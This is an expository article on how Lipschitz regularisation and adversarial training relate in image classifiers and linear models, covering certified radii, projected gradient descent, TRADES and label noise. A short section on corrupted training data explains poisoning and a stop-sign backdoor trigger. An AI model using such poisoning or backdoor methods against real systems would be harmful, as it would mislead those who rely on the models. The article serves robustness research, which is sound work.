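# Lipschitz regularisation and adversarial training: how they are related and how far they protect against noisy or poisoned data

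## Lipschitz constants, adversarial training and corrupted data

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Trained neural networks do this well on ordinary pictures, but a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can change the label. An input deliberately altered to cause such an error is called an adversarial example. Two families of training methods are meant to prevent these errors. Lipschitz regularisation limits how fast the classifier's output can change as its input changes. Adversarial training includes altered inputs in training so that the classifier learns to label them correctly too.

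Lipschitz regularisation and adversarial training seem to produce the same property, since a classifier that ignores small changes to its input should have an output that changes slowly. Whether they do is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one. Another question is whether either method helps when the training data, rather than later inputs, are corrupted.

### Scores, margins and slopes

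A classifier with K classes uses a score function F, which maps an input x (a list of numbers) to K scores, and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the scores fit the label y poorly. The usual loss, cross-entropy, converts the scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the labelled class's probability.

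The margin is the score of the labelled class minus the highest other score. If a picture gets 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "fox", its margin is 2 when the label is "cat" and −2 when the label is "dog". A negative margin means that the predicted class differs from the label.

The Lipschitz constant L of F is the largest value of

‖F(u) − F(v)‖ / ‖u − v‖

over all pairs of different inputs u and v. The bars stand for a norm, a measure of size. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the l∞ norm is the largest absolute entry. This L is the global constant. The local Lipschitz constant at a point is the same ratio taken only over inputs within a small distance of that point, so it can never exceed the global one. It can be far smaller, because a function may be flat around every real picture and steep in some region that no picture occupies. The predicted label jumps at the boundary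 between two classes and so has no finite Lipschitz constant at all. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with bounded constants, point out, a "Lipschitz classifier" is shorthand for a classifier whose scores have one.

For a smooth function with a single output, the global Lipschitz constant equals the largest gradient norm. Along the straight line from v to u, the function never changes faster than that norm, so the ratio of its total change to the distance between v and u cannot exceed the norm either. The constant also cannot be smaller, because a tiny step along the gradient, taken where the gradient is largest, changes the function at that rate. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) adds the condition that the set of inputs must be convex, so that the line never leaves it. With several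 outputs, the matrix of partial derivatives replaces the gradient.

How far an adversary can move the output depends on the norm that limits the perturbation. For the linear function 3a − 4b, suppose the adversary can change a and b by up to 0.1 each. The worst change raises a and lowers b, and moves the output by 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7. If instead the whole perturbation can have l2 length at most 0.1, the worst change moves the output by 0.1 × √(3² + 4²) = 0.5. For a linear function, the worst effect under an l∞ limit is therefore the limit times the l1 norm of the gradient, the sum of its absolute entries. Under an l2 limit, it is the limit times the l2 norm of the gradient. The norm that gives the worst effect of a perturbation of size 1 on a linear function is called the dual norm, so l1 is dual to l∞ and l2 is dual to itself.

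### What a known Lipschitz constant guarantees

Together, a margin and a Lipschitz constant yield a proof of robustness. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, give the l2 version. Suppose F has Lipschitz constant L and an adversary adds a perturbation δ to a correctly classified input. The margin can shrink because the labelled class loses some amount a, because the best rival gains some amount b, or both. The best rival's score cannot rise by more than the largest rise of any single rival, so a and b are changes in two different entries of the score vector. The whole vector moves by at most L‖δ‖, hence a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². Under that limit a + b is largest when a and b are equal, and its value is then √2·L‖δ‖. The margin stays positive, and the prediction stays put, for every perturbation smaller than

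margin / (√2·L).

With a margin of 2 and L = 4, the radius is 2/5.66, or about 0.35. This calculation does not require a search over possible attacks. The local constant would work equally well, provided its neighbourhood contains all the perturbations being considered.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes a finer form of certification that bounds how fast the gap in score between the predicted class and each competing class can change, then checks every gap. This helps when the competing class with the highest score is not the one whose score can rise fastest.

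The guarantee shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. For a misclassified input, the same calculation, with the predicted class in place of the labelled one, proves that no perturbation within the radius will correct the error. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which the proof covers the stated radius. The proof also needs a true upper bound on L. Power iteration, a common way to estimate how far a weight matrix can stretch a vector, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small an L and too large a radius. Brau and colleagues describe a test in which a flawed certifier passed 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius.

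Doubling every score changes no predictions, because the highest score is still the highest. L rises from 4 to 8 and the margin from 2 to 4, but the radius is still 0.35. Only the ratio of margin to L indicates robustness, since a low L or a large margin alone may just reflect the scale of the scores. Brau and colleagues plot one photograph for which an ordinary network's margin of 10.2 falls to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07, while a network with L fixed at 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph.

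Once a network classifies its training examples correctly, ordinary training can reduce the cross-entropy loss further by scaling up all the network's scores, which also increases its Lipschitz constant. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) points out that, similarly, training for a larger margin in the scores need not move the decision boundary away from the data. Any comparison of two trained networks' Lipschitz constants therefore has to account for the scale of their scores.

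### Ways to limit the constant

Computing a neural network's Lipschitz constant L exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general, and practical methods control a proxy for L instead.

A gradient penalty is an extra term in the training loss that grows with the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. It penalises sensitivity to the input directly, but only at the points where training evaluates the gradient. The function may still be steep a short distance away, so Tsuzuku and colleagues warn that small gradients at the data points can give a false sense of security.

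Limits on the weight matrices constrain the network at every input. A linear layer's Lipschitz constant in the l2 norm is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its matrix stretches any vector. ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1. Constants multiply when layers follow one another, so the product of the spectral norms is an upper bound on L for the whole network. The bound is often loose, because an input change reaches it only if it leaves each layer in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most and ReLU removes none of it. Luo and colleagues cite an idealised calculation in which those directions are random and independent, and the product overstates L by a factor of about π for every junction between layers, or roughly 30,000 for ten layers. Trained layers are not independent, so this is only an illustration.

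Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the slack in a small image network. Without regularisation, their upper bound on L was about 40 times their estimate of the true global constant, while the global constant was only 1.13 times the local one. The median certified radius was 0.012, whereas the median perturbation an attack needed was 0.97. They then used Lipschitz-margin training, which builds the bound into the loss by adding √2·c·L to every score except that of the labelled class, so that the loss is small only if the guarantee holds at radius c. The ratio of the upper bound to the estimated global constant fell to 1.42, and the median certified radius rose to 1.02. The ratios rest on the steepest gradients the researchers could find, so the true constants may be somewhat larger. In a larger network for reading house numbers, their method certified more than half of the test images at a radius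 of 0.029, which methods that restrict only the weight matrices could not match. One reason they give is that those methods do not restrict batch normalisation, a layer that rescales its inputs and can therefore scale the signal back up and cancel the restriction. Lipschitz-margin training includes this layer in the bound.

The strictest option is a 1-Lipschitz network, whose layers cannot enlarge a change in their input. Designers typically use orthogonal matrices, which preserve length, or divide each matrix by its spectral norm. L is then at most 1 by construction, and computing a certificate takes one evaluation of the network. These designs do not carry over directly to transformers, the architecture of language models, because standard dot-product attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant.

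### Adversarial training

Adversarial training leaves L alone and goes after the errors. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the highest loss an adversary can cause with a perturbation no larger than the perturbation radius ε. The trainer chooses weights to keep this worst-case loss small, which is the outer minimum. For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so training uses an approximate attack, usually projected gradient descent. For an l∞ limit, projected gradient descent runs as follows.

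1. Start from a random point within ε of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every input coordinate by a fixed small step α in the direction that raises the loss, using only the sign of the gradient.
4. Project back: if a coordinate has strayed more than ε from its original value, return it to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and restart from other random points if a stronger attack is worth the cost.

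The trainer then updates the weights on the perturbed input as if it were an ordinary example. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of size ε from the original input.

To test the approximation, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. It ended at many different perturbations, but their losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The result is good evidence about such attacks but not a proof, since an isolated and much worse perturbation could still exist. Robust accuracy, the accuracy on inputs perturbed by a stated attack, can therefore overstate a network's robustness, because a stronger attack may succeed where the stated one failed. Certified accuracy understates it,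 because a loose bound on L leaves many robust inputs without a proof, so the true figure lies between the two.

A widely used variant changes what the adversary attacks. TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced, minimises

loss(F(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of the difference between the predictions at x and x′.

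The first term is the ordinary loss on the unperturbed input. The second penalises any change in the prediction at nearby inputs, regardless of the label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes this change as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. The attack is again projected gradient descent, but it starts at a tiny random distance from x, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at x itself and the attack would get stuck there.

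Zhang and colleagues derived the objective by splitting the error under attack into two parts: inputs that the classifier gets wrong anyway, and inputs it gets right that lie within ε of a decision boundary. Reducing one part can increase the other. In their toy example, the correct label alternates along a line in stretches of length ε. The perfectly accurate classifier then fails on every input under attack, while a classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time with or without an attack. Their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, show a milder trade-off. Raising the penalty weight 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and cut ordinary accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. A heavy enough penalty favours a constant function, as does Lipschitz-margin training when c is very large.

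The second term of TRADES is an adversarial regulariser that does not use labels, which matters when labels may be wrong. If a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", standard adversarial training pushes the network to predict "dog" throughout the ball of radius ε around the picture. The second term of TRADES only pushes the network to make the same prediction throughout the ball, although the first term still pushes it to predict "dog" for the picture itself.

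### Three kinds of corruption

The discussion so far covers only perturbed test inputs, where someone alters the inputs to a finished model that was trained on sound data. Training data can also be corrupted, in different ways.

Label noise means wrong labels that no adversary put there, for example when an annotator marks a wolf as a husky or a web scraper takes the wrong caption.

Poisoned data are training data that an adversary has altered to change what the model learns. Some poisoning attacks are meant to lower overall accuracy. Others are meant to change the output for one chosen test input, such as a malicious file that the adversary wants to get past a filter, without affecting overall accuracy. A backdoor attack makes the model give a chosen output when the input contains a trigger. For example, the adversary pastes a small white square onto some training pictures of stop signs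 and labels them "speed limit". The trained model then classifies any stop sign with the square as a speed limit sign, but still classifies ordinary signs normally.

The margin guarantee does not carry over to these cases, because its proof assumes a fixed F and corrupted training data change F. A model trained on wrong labels can have large margins and a small L, which make its wrong answers provably stable. A backdoor trigger may also lie far outside the radius. For example, changing nine pixels from black (0) to white (1) is a perturbation of l2 size 3, more than eight times the radius of 0.35 in the worked example.

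A cap on L might still give some protection against wrong labels, because a function that fits both a mislabelled picture and correctly labelled ones close to it must change quickly between them. But label noise may not always make a network steeper. Luo and colleagues report an earlier result by Luo in which more label noise during training led to a smaller upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, because noisy labels weaken training's steady tendency to make the weights grow. That bound is the product of spectral norms, which may be far above L, and the result does not settle what happens when a network goes on to fit every wrong label.

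Two claims need to be checked against the evidence. The first is that adversarial training lowers the Lipschitz constant. This claim has a definite meaning only once we specify whether the constant is global or local, whether it is for the scores or the loss, and how the scores are scaled. The second is that a low Lipschitz constant protects a classifier against corrupted training data. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the guarantee for test inputs but left training with noisy labels to future work.

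## Proofs for linear models, where the match is exact

A linear model predicts with a weighted sum of the input's entries, w·x. Its slope is the same everywhere, so its local and global Lipschitz constants are equal, and a short formula gives the worst perturbation without a search. For these models, adversarial training is exactly ordinary training with an added penalty on the Lipschitz constant. The penalty has an unusual form, which matters a good deal when some labels are wrong.

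### The worst perturbation in linear regression

In regression the label y is a number, and the residual r = y − w·x is the error of the prediction. Ordinary training minimises the average squared residual. Now let an adversary add a perturbation Δ of norm at most ε to the input, which changes the residual to r − w·Δ. By the definition of the dual norm, written ‖w‖\*, the adversary can give w·Δ any value from −ε‖w‖\* to ε‖w‖\*. The worst choice pushes the residual further from zero, so |r| grows to |r| + ε‖w‖\*. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, start from the loss that results:

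average over the examples of (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖\*)².

The dual norm ‖w‖\* is also the model's Lipschitz constant, since the gradient of w·x is w at every input.

A linear model with weights (0.5, 0.1) predicts 0.7 for the input x = (1, 2). If the true value is y = 1, the residual is 0.30. Under an l∞ limit of ε = 0.1, each entry of x can change by at most 0.1. The dual norm is l1, and the l1 norm of the weights is 0.6, so the residual can grow by at most 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Lowering both entries of x by 0.1 produces this increase, since the prediction for (0.9, 1.9) is 0.64 and the residual is 0.36.

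Multiplying out the square shows what kind of penalty this is:

average of r² + 2ε‖w‖\* · (average of |r|) + ε²‖w‖\*².

The last term is an ordinary penalty on the squared Lipschitz constant. The middle term also penalises the Lipschitz constant, but its strength grows with the model's residuals and vanishes when they reach zero.

### Lasso and ridge regression

Statisticians have long penalised the size of w for other reasons. Lasso adds λ‖w‖₁ to the average squared residual and ridge regression adds λ‖w‖₂², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a linear model both are Lipschitz regularisation, lasso against l∞ perturbations and ridge against l2 ones. In *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) compared them with adversarial training on data from 442 diabetes patients, with ten measurements each. They plotted how each weight changed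 as λ or ε grew. Adversarial training in l∞ set some weights exactly to zero, as lasso does, and its curves looked very similar to lasso's.

The match is exact under conditions that keep the middle term's strength constant. Suppose all labels are positive, every feature averages zero over the training set, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its label. No residual is then negative, so the average absolute residual is the average label minus the average prediction. The average prediction is zero because the features average zero, which leaves only the average label. Since this does not depend on w, the middle term becomes a plain penalty on ‖w‖\*. Under these conditions, Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the l∞ adversarial solution is also the lasso solution for some λ, although no closed formula converts ε into λ. Similar reasoning links l2 adversarial training to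 ridge. If the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero, the match holds approximately in large samples whatever the signs of the labels.

Adversarial training and ridge regression differ when regularisation is very strong or very weak. Adversarial training sets every weight to zero once the radius ε reaches a finite value, whereas ridge regression only shrinks the weights towards zero. With a single training example, that value is the norm of its input, because the adversary can then erase the input. In the diabetes data, l2 adversarial training set all the weights to zero at a radius of about 0.3. The difference at small radii matters more for wrong labels.

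### A small radius fits every wrong label

A model with more weights than training examples can usually fit every label exactly, in infinitely many ways. The minimum-norm interpolator is the exact fit with the smallest ‖w‖\*. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, when the training inputs are linearly independent, this interpolator minimises the adversarial loss at every radius ε up to some positive threshold, and at none above it.

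With the single example x = (1, 2), y = 1 and an l∞ limit, the minimum-norm interpolator is (0, 0.5). At ε = 0.1 its residual under attack is 0.05, compared with 0.36 for the weights used earlier. The interpolator stays optimal up to ε = 2. If someone had mistakenly recorded the label as −1, training would return (0, −0.5) over the same range of radii, which fits the wrong label exactly.

A rough calculation shows where the threshold comes from. At the interpolator every residual is zero. Leaving a small residual r on one of n examples raises the loss through the middle term, by about 2ε‖w‖\*·|r|/n. In return the norm can fall by α|r|, where α is the rate at which the smallest interpolating norm changes with that example's label, and this lowers the loss by about 2ε²‖w‖\*·α|r|. The trade pays only if ε is greater than 1/(nα). The threshold is therefore

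1 / (n × the largest α),

and solving one convex optimisation problem yields all the α's. In the single-example case α is 0.5, which gives the threshold of 2. Ridge and lasso have no such threshold, because a small residual costs them only r²/n. That is negligible next to a saving proportional to |r|, so any positive λ moves them off the exact fit. In a simulation with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error of ridge and lasso fell gradually as λ shrank, while that of adversarial training dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted radius.

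Below the threshold, adversarial training gives no more protection against label noise than the minimum-norm solution. It fits every wrong label, and changing ε within that range does not change the solution. Ribeiro and colleagues derive a positive lower bound on the threshold that depends only on the inputs, so the problem exists for any set of labels. However, fitting wrong labels does not always ruin predictions on new inputs. On wheat genetics data with 1,000 features, well-tuned lasso and l∞ adversarial training clearly outperformed the minimum-norm interpolator, but the gap mostly closed as the number of features grew.

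A larger radius can help. Suppose each label is a true linear function of the input plus an error e, and write X for the matrix with one training input per row. For l∞ adversarial training, Ribeiro and colleagues bound the distance between the model's predictions and the true, error-free values whenever

ε > 3‖Xᵀe‖∞ / ‖e‖₁.

If the errors are independent Gaussian noise, they largely cancel in the numerator, so the required radius shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and so does the bound on the average squared distance. For large n this radius must lie above the interpolation threshold, because an interpolator reproduces all the noise and could not satisfy a bound that keeps shrinking.

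Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so ε can stay the same, whereas the λ in the corresponding guarantee for lasso must double. This is because noisier labels leave larger residuals, which automatically strengthen the penalty through the middle term.

The condition is much harder to meet when the errors follow a pattern in the inputs. Suppose every feature is +1 or −1 and every error has the same sign as one particular feature. The errors then add up instead of cancelling, and the required radius is at least 3 no matter how many examples there are. A radius of 1 is already enough to set every weight to zero, so the guarantee here covers only a model that ignores its inputs. An adversary who chooses which labels to corrupt could create such a pattern, though random mistakes rarely would.

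### Logistic loss puts the penalty inside

For classification with labels +1 and −1, let w·x + b be the score gap between the two classes. The margin is m = y(w·x + b), and cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)). The worst perturbation lowers every margin by ε‖w‖\*, so the loss under attack is

log(1 + e^(−(m − ε‖w‖\*))).

Ribeiro and colleagues prove a version for any convex loss that never rises as the margin grows. The Lipschitz constant now sits inside the loss, so its effect depends on the example. With weights (1, −2) and an l∞ radius of 0.1, every margin falls by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, with very different consequences:

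| Margin before the attack | Loss before | Loss after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00006 | 0.00002 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.403 | 0.090 |
| −10 | 10.000 | 10.300 | 0.300 |

The penalty almost disappears for examples that the model fits confidently and applies at full strength to those it gets wrong. The formula does not distinguish hard examples from mislabelled ones. If a picture of a 3 is labelled "7" and the model still predicts "3", the margin is negative and the full penalty applies. Training then pushes the model both to fit the wrong label and to shrink its weights. Once the model confidently predicts "7", the penalty for that example almost disappears.

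Weight decay instead adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the training loss. In its l1 form, the penalty is λ‖w‖₁, added outside the logarithm, so the weights (1, −2) add 3λ to the loss whatever the margins are. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, describe the contrast geometrically. The margin equals ‖w‖\* times an example's distance from the decision boundary, counted as negative on the wrong side. Adversarial training subtracts ε from that distance, which shifts every example towards the wrong side. Weight decay leaves the examples in place and limits ‖w‖\*, which determines how sharply the loss changes across the boundary.

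It follows from the formula that adversarial training need not lower the Lipschitz constant. Suppose some boundary separates the two classes with every training example more than ε away from it. Each distance minus ε is then positive, so multiplying w and b by ever larger numbers drives the loss under attack towards zero. The Lipschitz constant of the scores therefore grows without limit, as in ordinary training, unless a separate penalty such as weight decay stops it. When the training inputs are linearly independent, such a boundary exists for any labelling, including one with wrong labels, provided ε is small enough. Logistic regression therefore has a version of the small-radius problem.

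A large radius can make labels wrong in effect, because an example shifted by more than its distance to a good boundary can belong on the other side. Galloway and colleagues tested weight decay and adversarial training on handwritten 3s and 7s with an l∞ attack of size 0.25, a quarter of the full pixel range. An undefended logistic regression misclassified 99% of the attacked test images. l2 weight decay reduced this to 59% but raised the error on clean images from 1.6% to 4%. Adversarial training at the same radius reached about 29% error under attack with roughly the same clean error, but at a radius of 0.5 the model failed to train.

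Galloway and colleagues nevertheless prefer weight decay, partly because of another attack that changes only a few pixels by a large amount. This attack quickly reduced the adversarially trained model to chance accuracy, while the model with l2 weight decay remained reasonably accurate. One possible reason is that l∞ adversarial training penalises the l1 norm, the dual of l∞, and this penalty tends to concentrate the weights on few pixels. But the adversarially trained model wasn't trained to resist such changes, and it did much better than the l2-decayed model against the attack it was trained on. One two-class task with a very large perturbation radius is weak evidence for a general ranking of the two methods.

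### Support vector machines and shared budgets

A support vector machine is a linear classifier that minimises the total hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m) summed over the examples, plus a penalty c‖w‖\* outside the loss. (The usual version squares the norm, which only changes the value of c.) *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) proves that this is equivalent to training on the hinge loss alone against an adversary that can perturb any of the inputs, as long as the norms of all the perturbations add up to at most c. The penalty is outside the loss because the adversary has one budget for the whole training set.

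Their proof assumes that no linear boundary separates the training data. For any w, at least one example then has a negative margin, so its hinge loss rises by exactly as much as its margin falls. Using the whole budget on that example raises the total loss by c‖w‖\*. No other division of the budget raises it more, because the hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls. If the data are separable, c‖w‖\* is only an upper limit on the increase.

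Standard adversarial training gives each of the n examples its own budget of c, so the total perturbation can reach nc and the penalty can be up to n times as strong. Xu and colleagues consider this too pessimistic for ordinary noise, since it assumes the worst for every example at once. Their adversary changes the training inputs but not the labels, so the theorem gives reason to expect support vector machines to tolerate noisy measurements, but little reason to expect them to tolerate wrong labels.

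Regression follows the same pattern. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) cites a result for an adversary who may change all the training inputs together, with the squares of all the changes summing to at most γ². The worst case adds γ‖w‖₂ to the square root of the summed squared residuals, which gives a form of ridge regression without the squares. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, connect the two kinds of budget. In their family of problems example i receives a budget tᵢ, and a parameter p, from 2 to infinity, controls how unevenly the adversary may divide the total. At p = ∞ no budget may exceed ε, which is adversarial training. At p = 2 only the root mean square of the budgets must stay within ε, and the loss under attack becomes

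(root mean square residual + ε‖w‖\*)².

Under an l∞ limit this corresponds to the square-root lasso, a variant of lasso designed so that the penalty strength need not depend on the noise level. Stefansson and colleagues prove that, throughout the family, small radii give the minimum-norm interpolator and large radii give zero weights. So sharing the budget this way does not stop a model trained with a small radius from fitting every wrong label.

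### Kernel methods

A kernel method applies a linear model to a transformed input φ(x), which may have infinitely many features. It computes only a kernel function k(x, x′), which gives the inner product of two transformed inputs, and never φ(x). The resulting function f can be highly nonlinear in x, but its norm ‖f‖ serves the same purpose as ‖w‖₂ and bounds how fast f changes relative to the distance between transformed inputs.

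Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the adversary perturb φ(x) instead of x. The earlier derivation still applies, and the worst-case loss on an example is (|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)². This is at least as large as the loss from any input perturbation that moves φ(x) by no more than ε, so a low value guarantees a low loss under all such perturbations. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖₂²), for instance, moving the input by 0.1 moves its features by about 0.14, so a feature radius of 0.14 roughly covers an input radius of 0.1. The guarantee can be pessimistic because many feature perturbations don't correspond to any input.

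The new method withstood attack better than kernel ridge regression in a test on predicting the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish. Without an attack, both methods had an R² of 0.57, with the new method at its default radius (R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the mean). Under an l∞ attack of size 0.1 on the inputs, ridge regression fell to −0.16 and the new method to 0.13. A larger feature radius raised the new method's score under attack to 0.30 but cut its score on clean data to 0.38. Adversarial training on the inputs scored −0.14 to −0.11 under the same attack, perhaps because its inner maximisation has no exact solution and is harder to optimise. The researchers do not aim for robustness to label noise, and their loss keeps the same middle term as linear regression.

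Kernel models can also be fairly robust without adversarial training. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found that kernel models kept more of their accuracy under attack than ordinarily trained neural networks, by up to 40 percentage points in some multiclass tasks. These models included kernel ridge regression, which fits its training data almost exactly. So a model can fit its training labels closely and still be robust to perturbed test inputs, at least on standard image sets, where most labels are correct.

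### What linear models cannot show about networks

Kernel methods use features fixed before training, whereas networks learn theirs. Yadav and colleagues also tested kernel machines that repeatedly adjust their features to the data. These kept nearly all of the original robustness, but their robustness could decline with further rounds of adjustment, which can't be predicted from a theorem about fixed features.

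A linear model also has the same slope everywhere, so lowering it at the training points lowers it at all other points. The proofs therefore do not show whether adversarial training makes a network flatter everywhere or only near its training data. The worst perturbation of a linear classifier has the same direction for every example of a class, but in a network the direction varies from input to input and the dual-norm formula is only a first-order approximation. The proofs also assume that the attack finds the worst perturbation, so they do not cover training against attacks that miss it.

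Outside linear models, adversarial training can still be a form of regularisation without penalising steepness. *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026) builds on a proof that, for two-class classifiers, adversarial training amounts to adding a penalty on a "nonlocal" length of the decision boundary. The penalty roughly measures how much of the data lies within ε of the boundary. Multiplying all the scores by ten would change the Lipschitz constant but not this penalty, which depends on where the boundary runs.

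## Proofs for neural networks under small perturbations

Neural networks are not linear, but most functions are nearly linear over a small enough region. For a small enough perturbation radius, the formula for the worst perturbation of a linear model therefore holds approximately for networks, with a different slope at each input. Adversarial training then resembles a penalty on the network's steepness at the training inputs.

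### The worst loss to first order

Write ℓ(x) for the loss at input x, with the label and the weights fixed, and ∇ℓ(x) for its gradient with respect to the input. If ℓ is smooth, then

ℓ(x + δ) = ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ(x)·δ + an error of order ‖δ‖².

The middle term is linear in δ, so its largest value over all perturbations of size at most ε is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. It follows that

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ) = ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖\* + an error of order ε².

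In the logistic example with weights (1, −2), making the radius ε ten times smaller makes the approximation error about a hundred times smaller. At a margin of 1, the logistic loss changes at a rate of 0.269 per unit of margin and the weights have a dual norm of 3, so the loss gradient has a dual norm of 0.807. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives a rise in loss of 0.081, and the true rise is 0.090. For ε = 0.01, it gives 0.00807, and the true rise is 0.00816.

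Averaging the formula over the training examples turns adversarial training into ordinary training with a gradient penalty of strength ε. Under an l∞ limit, the fast gradient sign method maximises the linear term in one step. *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss* (Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi, 2018) proves that training on these one-step attacks is equivalent to training with this gradient penalty, up to terms of order ε².

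The formula compares two training objectives for one fixed network, but training changes the network and may produce one whose gradient changes so quickly near the data that the error term is large. Suppose the loss is flat within a distance of 0.01 of a training input and rises with slope 100 beyond that. The gradient penalty at the input is zero, yet an attack of radius 0.1 raises the loss by 0.09 × 100 = 9. A one-step attack uses only the gradient at its starting point and can miss this rise, which is one reason one-step adversarial training sometimes fails. Bungert and Stinson (2024), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, note that most derivations of the gradient penalty were formal rather than rigorous. Even a rigorous derivation for residual networks, a common design in which each block adds its output to its input, does not show that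 the networks minimising the two objectives are similar.

### Average steepness and greatest steepness

The gradient penalty averages steepness over the training examples, whereas the Lipschitz constant is the greatest steepness anywhere. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, put both into one objective:

average loss + ε · (average gradient norm) + λ · (Lipschitz constant).

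They call the middle term total variation, a name from image processing for the total amount by which a function rises and falls. In their interpretation, adversarial training contributes the middle term and Lipschitz regularisation contributes the last one.

The two terms can differ greatly. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a function rises steadily from 0 to 1 over part of that interval and is flat elsewhere. If the rise takes up a tenth of the interval, the slope is 10 for a tenth of the data, and the average slope is 1. Narrowing the rise to a thousandth of the interval increases the Lipschitz constant from 10 to 1,000, but the average slope is still 1, so a penalty on the average doesn't change. If no data lie where the function rises, the average is zero however steep the rise is.

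The largest gradient norm over all inputs is impractical to compute, so these researchers penalise the largest one in each training batch. This gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of the loss. Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi report that, for their image networks, an upper bound computed as the product of the weight matrices' norms lay between 10¹² and 10²³, while the gradients on the data gave estimates of around 10. They consider the low estimate accurate enough because it gives useful predictions of robustness. That is a reason to trust it near the data, but the loss could still be much steeper elsewhere.

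In an experiment on CIFAR-10, Finlay, Calder and colleagues measured both kinds of steepness on the test images, along with the median l2 perturbation that an attack needed to cause an error:

| Training | Average loss gradient | Largest loss gradient | Median perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.90 | 85.2 | 0.09 |
| Penalty on the average (ε = 0.01) | 0.59 | 32.1 | 0.30 |
| Penalties on the average and the largest (λ = 0.1) | 0.55 | 4.1 | 0.31 |

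Adding the second penalty cut the largest gradient to about an eighth but barely changed the median perturbation needed. For a typical image, the average gradient seems to matter more than the largest one, although a median would not reveal an improvement limited to the few most vulnerable images. The average gradient is not a reliable measure of robustness either. When the researchers raised ε to 0.1 and kept λ at 0.1, the average loss gradient rose to 1.19, yet the median perturbation needed also rose, to 0.48.

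A penalty on the true Lipschitz constant would have the further advantage of limiting how fast the function changes between and beyond the training examples. Under additional conditions on the loss and the data, Finlay, Calder and colleagues prove that as the training set grows, functions trained with such a penalty converge to the same values wherever data occur. The proof does not cover the batch estimate they used in their experiments.

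### A flat loss does not mean flat scores

The gradient penalty acts on the loss, while the margin guarantee needs a Lipschitz constant for the scores. With two classes, let s be the score of the correct class minus the other score, and let p be the probability that the network gives the correct class. For cross-entropy,

‖∇ℓ(x)‖ = (1 − p) · ‖∇s(x)‖.

Suppose ∇s has norm 5. The loss gradient then has norm 2.5 when p is 0.5 and norm 0.05 when p is 0.99. The scores are equally steep in both cases, but the penalty is fifty times smaller for the confident prediction.

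Doubling every score makes the mismatch worse. The norm of ∇s rises from 5 to 10, but p rises from 0.99 to about 0.9999, so the norm of the loss gradient falls from 0.05 to about 0.001. A low average loss gradient may therefore mean only that the network is confident.

The loss gradient can also lead to an overestimate of the distance to the decision boundary. Finlay, Calder and colleagues estimate the perturbation needed for an error by dividing the required rise in loss by the norm of the loss gradient. At p = 0.99 the loss is 0.010, and with two classes it must reach log 2, or 0.693, before the prediction changes. The estimate is 0.683/0.05, or about 13.7. But s is log 99, or about 4.6, so if s falls at its full rate of 5, the boundary is 0.92 away. The estimate is about 15 times too large because the loss becomes steeper as the network becomes less confident. Adversarial training with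 a radius of 1 and several attack steps would find the error that the gradient penalty misses.

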